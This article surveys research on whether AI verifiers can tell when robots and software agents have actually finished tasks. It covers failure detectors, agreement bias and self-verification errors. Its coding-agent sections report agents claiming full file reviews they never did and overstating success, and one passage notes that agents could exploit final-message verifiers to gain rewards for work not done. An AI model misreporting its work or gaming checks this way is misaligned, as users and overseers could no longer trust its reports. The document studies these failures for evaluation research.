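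The overlap is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how often the detectors are wrong. Suppose two detectors each misjudge a quarter of the recordings, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong on 1/16 of the recordings and at least one would be wrong on 7/16, so the overlap would be 1/7, or about 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma each have an error rate close to a quarter, and their overlap was 0.27. That is about twice what unrelated errors would produce, though each model still made most of its errors on recordings that the other judged correctly.

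The highest overlap, 0.82, was between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which both tend to answer "failure" whatever the recording shows. Even without those two, there were 59 recordings that all 11 other detectors got wrong.

A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone in that experiment, and took about three times as much computation. On assembly the vote scored only 0.55. A vote can correct one detector's mistake only if the other two judge the recording correctly, and on assembly even the best detectors were not far above chance.

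Different robot policies also tend to fail in the same scenes. Guru and colleagues ran three policies with different designs on the same 1,000 cluttered scenes. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with the 5.5 or so expected if their successes had been unrelated. Some scenes are easier, which probably explains much of this overlap. Success rates were less than half as high in scenes with at least five other objects near the target as in scenes with none.

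The team also suspects the training data. All three policies learned from DROID, the collection of household robot recordings. Only 69 of the 396 DROID recordings sampled had four or more other objects near the target. The team didn't retrain a policy on more cluttered scenes, so this remains a hypothesis. The models that judged the recordings were separate from the policies, and the results don't show whether the judges failed on the same scenes as the robots.

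### Cropping the picture

In a typical robot video, only a small part of the image shows whether the robot succeeded, so Navasardyan and colleagues tried removing the rest. They gave a model four frames and the instruction, and it drew a rectangle around the area that would show whether the attempt had worked. For the mug, the rectangle would presumably enclose the drawer. The software cropped images from fixed cameras to that rectangle but left images from moving cameras whole. A detector then judged the cropped recording in the usual way.

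With Gemini 3 Flash doing both jobs, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy by about 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. The net gain was small because cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most where the camera covered a wide area and the important object was small, with a gain of nearly 11 points on one simulated collection. It made the results worse in three of the 13 scored collections, and the model also caught two fewer of the failed kitchen chores.

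In trials with Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image made the results worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than from magnifying the area. Judgements of assembly tasks remained close to chance, at 0.59.

### Does specialised training help?

All five specialised detectors in FailBench scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each detector with the model it was built from, using the same prompt and settings, and none scored higher. ViFailback-8B scored 8.8 points lower than its starting model, RoboReward-8B 5.7 and RoboFAC-7B 4.0, while the other two scored almost the same as theirs. Guardian, one of those two, came close only because of two collections from its own developers. On one of these it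 scored 0.85 against its starting model's 0.56, but over the other 11 collections it averaged 0.596 against 0.639.

Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward-8B, came to the opposite conclusion about specialised training. They trained a Qwen3-VL model on 45,072 examples to score attempts from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a completed task. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 other examples by their mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score r̂ and the correct score r:

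MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

RoboReward-8B had the lowest error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini had 0.691, GPT-5 had 0.811, and RoboReward-8B's base model had 0.892. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector in FailBench, came twelfth with 0.917.

The team also used the scores to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, in which a policy repeats a task and shifts towards movements that earn higher scores. They measured each policy's success rate over 20 trials per task.

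| Source of the scores | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, the robot succeeded 10 times after training with RoboReward-8B's scores and twice with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's, a large difference even for 20 trials. But the team didn't train a policy with scores from the original Qwen3-VL model or GPT-5 mini. The experiment therefore shows that RoboReward-8B's scores were better for training than one robotics model's, but not how much of that advantage came from specialised training. The two tasks were new, but the arm was a WidowX, a type that appears in thousands of RoboReward's training examples.

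Part of the disagreement comes from what each test scores. FailBench counts right and wrong answers, while *RoboReward* measures how far a model's score is from the correct one. Suppose five successes deserve a 5 and five failures deserve a 3. A model that gives every attempt a 4 has an average error of 1, and so does a model that gives the successes a 5 and the failures a 1, but only the second model distinguishes the successes from the failures.

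FailBench includes 100 recordings from RoboReward's own test but scores the models differently. Navasardyan and colleagues counted recordings with a correct score of 5 as successes and those with a 2 or 3 as failures, and left out the 4s, which are the closest calls. Even without these, RoboReward-8B, which had ranked first on RoboReward's test, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.71, the same as the model it started from. Gemini 3 Flash, which had ranked twelfth, had 0.86.

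Most of the recordings available to Lee and colleagues showed successful demonstrations, so they had to create examples of failure. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut off the ends of successful videos. These examples teach a model to compare the instruction with the video, but they include few of the slipped grasps and near misses that occur when a robot really fails.

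Adding manufactured failures to the training data of a smaller version of RoboReward greatly improved its scores on similar examples but did not help it judge natural failures. Its average error over the whole test was 0.845 with the manufactured failures and 1.450 without them. On recordings from RoboArena, where the failures were natural, its error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. Natural failures in the training data may have helped more, since RoboReward-8B had a lower error on RoboArena (0.768) than the model it was trained from (0.847).

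GPT-5 mini may also have had an advantage in RoboReward's ranking. It helped create the manufactured failures and checked their labels, and the people who verified the test examples could see its explanations. That might be why it ranked above the larger GPT-5. RoboReward-8B may have had a similar advantage, because it learned from labels of the same kind. The team didn't test for this effect.

Finally, RoboReward's training and test examples came from the same collections, although their task descriptions were kept separate, while most of FailBench comes from other collections. RoboReward-8B judged all 30 of the failed kitchen chores successful, and these came from a project outside its training data. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6%, but calling every attempt in that test a failure would have scored 79.7%.

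The results are compatible if specialised training mostly teaches a model about particular robots, cameras and kinds of failure. Such training could then be worthwhile for a laboratory teaching one robot at one table. FailBench is the more relevant test for a household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a strong general model does better on it.

### Homes and newer models

Every FailBench recording, even of household tasks, shows an arm with a two-finger gripper working at a tabletop, and none shows a robot that drives around a kitchen. Most of the recordings come from a fixed camera outside the robot, sometimes with a second camera on the wrist, whereas a household robot has to judge its work from cameras that move with it. Four of the collections include force or sound recordings, which might reveal whether a gripper made contact, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only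 images and instructions.

The models tested are also older than the current ones. GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in FailBench, dates from 2024. Guru and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4, which averaged 46.0% on their five outcomes. Neither of these studies nor *RoboReward* included Gemini Robotics ER 2. Newer models may well do better than 0.77, but we can't tell from these tests by how much.

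Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, used GPT-6 Astra as a verifier to judge movements that a robot had not yet made. In simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, a policy proposed two short movements at a time and Astra chose between them. Each decision took about 7.4 seconds with Astra and 0.7 seconds with a small verifier that the team had trained separately for each task on the outcomes of the same policy's earlier attempts.

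The small verifier also had the highest average success rate, 82.3%, compared with 78.8% for the policy alone. It received more information about earlier steps than Astra did, so the comparison between them is uneven. Still, the result is another example of specialised training working well on the robot and tasks that supplied the training data. Choosing the better of two movements is a different problem from recognising a finished task, so Astra's results here don't indicate how often it would be right about a mug in a closed drawer.

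## How well do software agents know whether they have finished?

A software agent's work should be easier to check than a household robot's, because a script can read the files and databases that hold the result. But many agents work by looking at screenshots and clicking, and what the screen shows can differ from what is saved on disk.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 desktop tasks for *OpenComputer*, with scripts that check the outcome. In one task, the agent has to open a spreadsheet, work out sales commissions and save the file. Suppose an agent fills in the right formulas but stops without saving. For someone who sold 12,000, the screen shows a rate of 8% and a commission of 960, so a verifier that sees only the screen could reasonably judge the task done. But the rate and commission columns in the file on disk are still empty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA*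 that a screen can show edited text, but checking whether the program saved it requires reading the file.

A script can catch this error by opening the file and reading one cell. OpenComputer's scripts check that the workbook is saved, but in programs where saving matters, its software also tries to save open files after the agent stops. An agent that didn't save its work could still pass, so the benchmark may undercount an error that would matter on a real computer.

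Even a saved result can be hard to judge from a screenshot. In another spreadsheet example, an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell instead of putting the two words in adjacent cells, which looks almost the same. Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 attempts and compared their verdicts with those of the scripts and a model judge that could request extra screenshots. The scripts matched the human verdicts on 113 attempts, and the model matched them on 95. The comparison favours scripts somewhat, because the team had left out 17 tasks that a script couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

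### Judging web tasks from the record

A user's agent usually can't read a website's database, so its verifier has to work from a record of clicks, pages and screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* tests how well language models can judge success from such records. Agents built on four models attempted tasks ranging from online shopping to company IT systems, and experts labelled 1,302 recorded attempts. When a second expert labelled one agent's attempts on one group of tasks, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

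The main score is *precision*, the share of a judge's "done" verdicts that are correct. None of the 12 model judges exceeded 70%. The best, GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. It recognised 83.1% of the successful attempts.

The benchmarks' own scripts had a higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted only 55.9% of the successes. One script, written to match the answer "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park. Grading errors can change which agent looks better. On one group of web tasks, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42.3% of the time and an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The scripts put these rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, so both ranked the weaker agent first.

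The judges also read the agent's written reasoning, which sometimes misled them. In one task, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was in the second, and the judge accepted this. In another task, an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge repeated this false claim. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 62.1% when it saw both the final screenshot and the page's text structure, and 60.7% when it saw neither, so its verdicts seem to have rested largely on the agent's own account.

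These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer verifiers can do much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false acceptance rates near zero for its Universal Verifier, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier web judges.

### Does it help to let the judge look around?

A desktop task can take hundreds of steps, and the evidence of failure may appear in only one of them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,373 combinations of an instruction and a screen recording, with a median length of 121 steps. People, not agents, made the recordings by writing pairs of similar instructions and carrying out both. The team then created failures by swapping the recordings. In one failure, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours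 and exports the logo as requested.

The team gave some judges small versions of all the screenshots at once. Others could use tools to search the record and open individual screenshots. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items for models that the team tested both ways.

| Judge | All screenshots at once | With tools | Average number of images opened with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
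| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 1.2 |

Tools greatly helped GPT-5.5 but hurt several other models. Apart from the smaller Gemma, which was close to chance with or without tools, every model that improved opened at least eight images on average, while every model that got worse opened six or fewer. Tools may also let a judge stop looking too early, but eight models aren't enough to establish this. The software around the model matters too, as Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% in one coding tool and 51.2% in another.

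In this test, the judges couldn't open the finished files. A judge with tools could search the list of actions for a save command but couldn't check whether the save had worked.

Judges with similar overall scores can also make opposite errors. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of successes and rejected 90% of failures. Qwen 3.6 27B with all the screenshots accepted 94% of successes but rejected only 61% of failures. When Lù and colleagues gave a judge only the instruction and the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing.

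Harmful side effects were the hardest failures to identify. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the right type of failure in 78% of cases where the agent missed the main goal, but in only 24% of cases where it caused a harmful side effect. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which a project update went to the wrong Slack channel.

These results probably understate how well judges would do on ordinary failures, because AgentHorizon contains near misses but no crashes or endless loops. GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6% on its easier items. The results may also overstate how well judges would do with real agents, because the recordings are of humans and don't include an agent's misleading explanation.

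### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call a model's tendency to approve flawed behaviour *agreement bias*. To measure it, they collected about 1,300 attempts by agents on web and desktop tasks. Scripts supplied the correct verdicts, after the team had fixed errors in the web scripts. Each model saw the screenshots and actions, without the agent's own explanations, and answered success, partial success or failure. Only a full success counted as 1, and the other two answers counted as 0. The team then calculated

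bias = (1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)

where r̂ᵢ is the model's verdict on attempt i and rᵢ is the script's. A positive result means that the model approved more attempts than the scripts did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.27, and all 14 model set-ups had a positive one.

This number partly depends on how often the agents fail, so the two error rates are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 45% of the failures and rejected only 6% of the successes. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the smallest bias, 0.08, but still accepted 22% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes.

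Andrade and colleagues tried several ways of spending more computation on each verdict. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Web: failures accepted | Web: successes rejected | Desktop: failures accepted | Desktop: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53% | 10% | 37% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 52% | 8% | 38% | 3% |
| Extended reasoning | 45% | 10% | 27% | 5% |
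| Extended reasoning and majority vote | 45% | 9% | 29% | 5% |
| Two steps | 29% | 16% | 19% | 8% |
| Two steps with extended reasoning | 30% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

Majority voting can't help much if a model is wrong more often than right. When the team asked repeatedly about failed web attempts, 48% of the answers were correct. With exactly that chance of being right on each of five independent votes, a model's majority answer would be correct only 46% of the time. Extended reasoning helped more, but models still justified mistaken approvals in their explanations.

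The remedy that worked best was to make the model state its expectations before it saw the full attempt:

k = M(q, s₀)

r = M(q, τ, k)

Here M is the model, q the instruction, s₀ the first screenshot, k the expectations, τ the full trajectory and r the verdict. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, k might include sorting by price and completing the checkout. In the second step, the model compares the attempt with these expectations. Andrade and colleagues think the method works because the model uses its knowledge of the task before the agent's behaviour can influence the model. Before starting the mug task, a robot could write down that the mug should be visible inside the drawer before the drawer closes.

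The two-step method also rejected more successes, although some of those rejections are defensible. For example, an agent that buys the first search result passes the script if that product happens to be the cheapest. The two-step method rejected such attempts because the agent had never compared prices.

The two-step verifier's verdicts also helped agents more while they worked. On the web tasks, an agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with the two-step one. On a simulated robot task that ended with hanging up a tool, the ordinary verifier lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step one raised it to 32%. The two-step verifier still accepted 29% of the failed web attempts, and the team attributes many of its remaining errors to trouble combining images with language.

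### What coding agents claim to have done

A coding agent usually ends with a written report, which may be all the user reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports match the work. The researchers asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had read, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

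In 1,140 runs across 12 models, agents missed at least one file 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the missed files in its report. The table shows the number of runs for the eight commercial models.

| Model | Runs | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
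| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

Grok-4.6 looks the most honest if we count only explicit false claims, but more than half of its reports omitted the gap. Claude Opus 5's reports disclosed gaps most often, in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs. A Claude model, Opus 4.8, classified the reports, which may have introduced bias, but the data on which files an agent had read came only from the log.

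The team had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

Developers also track false claims of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores them in its 2026 system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models), and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them.

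File reviews make it tempting to skip work, so the rates may differ for other jobs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked at real conversations between developers and agents. Of 435 work reports, 162, or 37%, contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change ensured that the tables in a database would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every command meant to create a table. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a challenged claim.

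### Tests written by the agent

A coding agent can run tests to support its claim that it has finished, but it often writes those tests itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. A search for tampering found no added markers for skipping tests, and no case where code passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. But hidden tests that the agents hadn't written confirmed 13 cases where agents claimed more than they had achieved.

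An agent can write a bad test without cheating. Suppose it has to program the commission rule and misreads "above 20,000" as "20,000 or more". On sales of exactly 20,000, its code pays 10% (2,000) instead of the correct 8% (1,600). If the agent then writes a test for that case, it will probably expect 2,000 there too, and the test will pass. Rerunning the test won't reveal the error, but a test written by someone who read the rule correctly would.

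The test still has some value because it would catch a typing error that made the program pay 200. The test checks whether the code does what the agent meant, which can differ from what the user asked for. No study seems to have measured how often agents build their own misreading into a test. Yang and colleagues found overstated claims with real edits and passing checks, but that category also includes other errors.

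### An honest error or a misleading report?

The agent with the commission rule makes an honest error, because its report fits all the evidence it has except the instruction it misread. But when an agent reports reading a file it never opened, its own log contradicts the report. A report can also mislead without a false sentence, by listing the findings and omitting that the agent didn't read half the files.

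Logs can show whether an agent ran a test or opened a file, but not why it then wrote something false. The agent might have lost track of what it had done, or training might have rewarded confident reports of success. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish claims without enough support from claims known to be false.

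*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compares final reports with the recorded work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. If the agents were just forgetful, we would expect some to report less than they had done. But nine reports are a small sample, and even a consistent tendency to overstate completion wouldn't show an intention to deceive.

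An agent's admission of a mistake isn't conclusive either, since a model that tends to agree with users might admit to one it didn't make. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the withdrawn claims against the records, and left 56 of 395 unresolved.

A verifier can find unsupported claims without determining intent. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common discrepancies and had it compare 419 reports with the work records. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The team also wrote the list and labelled the reports, so the score may be lower under someone else's definition of a faithful report.

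## When does a verifier make the same mistakes as the system it checks?

A robot can fail to put a mug in a drawer because its gripper slips on a wet handle, or because its model mistakes the rim of the drawer for the inside. If the gripper slips, the model will probably detect the failure in an image taken afterwards, because recognizing a mug on the floor doesn't depend on gripping well. But if the model mistook the rim for the inside, it is likely to make the same mistake when it checks an image of the mug on the rim. This is a *shared error*, in which the verifier accepts a failure for the same reason the actor produced it.

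### Is checking easier than doing?

The usual argument for self-verification is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of an equation such as x³ + 2x = 33. Finding a solution takes algebra or trial and error, but anyone given x = 3 can work out that 27 + 6 = 33. The check also uses a different procedure, so an algebra mistake is unlikely to recur in the check.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. The equation is an example of a *computational* gap. Someone who can recognise good prose but not write it has an *aesthetic* gap, and someone who can recognise a name but not recall it has a *factual* gap. The team measured the factual kind by training eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could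 produce the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers also declined faster than their ability to judge them.

The size of the gap depends on which wrong answers the verifier is given. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is easier to reject "Banana" than "London" as the capital of France. A model that checks its own work has particularly hard wrong answers to reject, because they are the ones it rated most plausible.

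An answer about an image often can't be checked the way a solution to an equation can, by substituting it back in. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification Mirage* that a proposed answer gives a verifier something to test but not the visual evidence needed to test it. To check whether a mug is inside a drawer or on its rim, for example, the verifier has to locate the mug and the rim again from the same pixels.

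A verifier can end up redoing the task in order to check it, even when no images are involved. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers and found that the verifiers tended to solve each problem themselves and compare results. On harder problems, their own solutions were more often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

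Still, the gap doesn't disappear on difficult work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of the time wrote solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and experts marked all 1,860 steps. On all but a few problems, the models graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so on those problems the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

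### Routes to a shared error

A verifier that gets the same image as the actor's model can't see anything the image leaves out, however capable it is. If the robot's arm hides the back of the drawer, for example, neither model can see the mug tip over the edge there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where a worker and a judge agree because both rely on one out-of-date source. According to that study, a judge adds most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use.

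A verifier that uses the same model as the robot can misread even a clear image in the same way. Suppose the model misidentifies a white sugar bowl as the mug, and the robot puts the bowl in the drawer. When the robot uses the model to check whether the mug is in the drawer, the model misidentifies the bowl again and outputs "yes". Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the model's input but doesn't change the weights that produced that answer.

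A verifier can make the same mistakes as the system it checks when both were trained on the same recordings, even if different developers trained them. If almost every recording of a robot closing a drawer comes from a successful attempt, both models could learn to treat a closed drawer as proof of success. Davidson and colleagues found a related problem with facts that change. After they trained models on a new answer, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Similarly, if a kitchen's owner moved the mugs from the left drawer to the right one, an actor with outdated training would use the left drawer, and a verifier trained on both arrangements might accept it. The experiment used only text, so applying it to kitchens is a guess.

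A verifier can repeat a system's mistake when its check is based on the same misreading of the instruction. Suppose an owner asks a robot to put a mug in the drawer, meaning the one under the kettle. The robot chooses the drawer by the sink, then writes its own check: "Is the mug in the drawer by the sink?" A verifier with a perfect view will correctly answer "yes", even though the mug is in the wrong drawer. Similarly, a coding agent that misreads a rule can write a test that its incorrect code passes. The nearest evidence is a manual review of wrong verdicts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). In these cases, verifiers mainly either accepted fragments of evidence as meeting a whole requirement or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. The review shows that verifiers misread requirements, but not that they do so in the same way as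 the system they check.

A verifier can repeat a robot's mistake if it reads the robot's report before looking for itself. If the report says "mug placed in drawer", the verifier can easily mistake an unclear shape at the back of the drawer for the mug. Jin and colleagues found an extreme form of this agreement bias in one small model, Phi-4-Multimodal. They took 255 answers the model had accepted and proposed a different answer to each of the same questions. The model accepted both answers in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where the two were a plain "yes" and "no".

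A verifier that can't see the log of an agent's work may rely on the agent's final message instead. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) warns that an agent could exploit this to earn rewards for work it did not do. Access to the log isn't enough on its own. The study included failures in which an agent's command to change data had no effect. The study's own verifier, Sauron, compared the log with the final state and scored 1.00 on a measure of separating faulty runs from sound ones. Two verifiers that had the log but missed the mismatch scored −0.10 and −0.20.

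Some verifiers don't examine the evidence they have. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of teams in which one agent does the work and a separate agent judges it, the judging agents had a false acceptance rate of 49.4%. The rate falls to 22.3% if the many runs without a verdict are included. A review of 384 false acceptances found that some verifiers had approved the work without inspecting any evidence from the working agent.

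If a household robot writes its own question and puts it to its own model, along with its final image and report, the check can repeat the robot's mistakes in all of these ways. Preventing only one of them may therefore change very little.

### Checking answers about medical images

Jin and colleagues tested whether models repeat their mistakes when they check their own answers without seeing the earlier conversation. They gave six open models questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which side of the body a feature was on. After a model answered, the same model received the image, the question and the proposed answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct.

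The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. About half of their verdicts were wrong, and in 27 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones. The team calls this combination of frequent errors and a bias toward acceptance a "verification mirage".

A model that accepts almost everything will accept its own errors too, without favouring them. To separate leniency from favouritism, the team collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without seeing who wrote each one. The team then used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were to all verifiers. The result is an odds ratio, where the odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. A ratio above 1 means that a model is more likely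 to accept a wrong answer if it wrote that answer itself.

| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 |

An odds ratio of 8.53 means that the odds of acceptance, not the probability, are 8.53 times as high. If a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 70% of its own comparable wrong answers at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

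The models might prefer their own answers, right or wrong, which researchers call *self-preference*. Jin and colleagues checked this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models tended to favour their own correct answers, but on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Gemma's difference was 26 points, and without it the average would be about 3. For Phi-4 and MedGemma, the preference was slightly weaker for wrong answers. The evidence that models favour their own wrong answers is strong, but it is less clear how much of this preference is specific to errors.

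The team then hid the proposed answer and had each model solve the question again from the same image. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers in the paper's appendix, 75.7% were repeated. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

To test whether the models were relying too little on the images, the team replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted about 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. This suggests that the information they took from the images did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't prove that they ignored the images, because some replacements may have shown the same medical feature. In a smaller test, marking the relevant area of the image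 or cropping the image to it didn't clearly help the models tell right answers from wrong ones either.

A fact that settled the question did help. Five models checked claims about whether a feature lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. With no extra information, they were correct in 48% of attempts. An accurate but irrelevant coordinate, such as the feature's height in a left-or-right question, lowered this to 44%, while the relevant coordinate raised it to 57%. In the mug example, the drawer's colour would be the irrelevant fact, and a reading from a weight sensor under the drawer would be the relevant one. These models were limited, though, since they reached only 57% even when they just had to compare the relevant coordinate with the midpoint.

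#### Five rounds of correction

Developers often feed a verifier's verdict back to the actor so it can improve its answer. Jin and colleagues did this for five rounds, adding the verifier's verdict and explanation to the prompt for each new answer. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5 to 5.9% ended up corrected.

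The loop lowered average accuracy over all the questions from 41.2% to 38.6%. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to give "a corrected answer" even when the previous answer had been judged correct.

These models were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the medical questions were hard for them. In a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The 71.0% is therefore not an estimate for a household robot with a leading model. The preference for a model's own errors appeared in all six models, so it could well extend to robots, but the study included no robot recordings.

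### A test between two answers

The team's fix, MirageCheck, changes the question the verifier has to answer. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted, and it uses the same model throughout.

Suppose the accepted answer is that the mug is inside the drawer. The model first answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer, and perhaps concludes that the mug is resting on the rim. A new call gets the two answers but no image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "Is the bottom of the mug above or below the rim?" Another call gets only the image and that question, and records what the image shows. A final call gets this observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The original answer remains accepted only if the final call chooses it.

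The second answer therefore only helps to define a narrower question and doesn't count as a vote. The model answers this question without knowing either of the first two answers. When the team let the model see both answers while it made the observation, false acceptance rose by about 3 percentage points.

The table shows the results for one of the datasets, PMC-VQA.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
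|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Reject if a second answer disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck rejected far more wrong answers than the ordinary check, but also twice as many right ones. Jin and colleagues compared it across all the datasets with Andrade and colleagues' two-step method, in which a model states its expectations before judging. The abstract of *Verification Mirage* reports a 14.6-percentage-point reduction in false acceptance, while the averages in its main results give 19.4. Balanced accuracy rose by only about 3 points, to roughly 60%, and on the hardest dataset it was slightly lower than with the ordinary check.

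With MirageCheck, average accuracy was almost unchanged after the five-round loop, at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, although for MedGemma it rose on three of the five datasets. MirageCheck mostly stopped the loop from making answers worse and did little to correct them. It also took an average of about nine model calls per answer. A majority vote between ordinary checks, also using nine calls, accepted more wrong answers than MirageCheck did.

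### Would another model catch the error?

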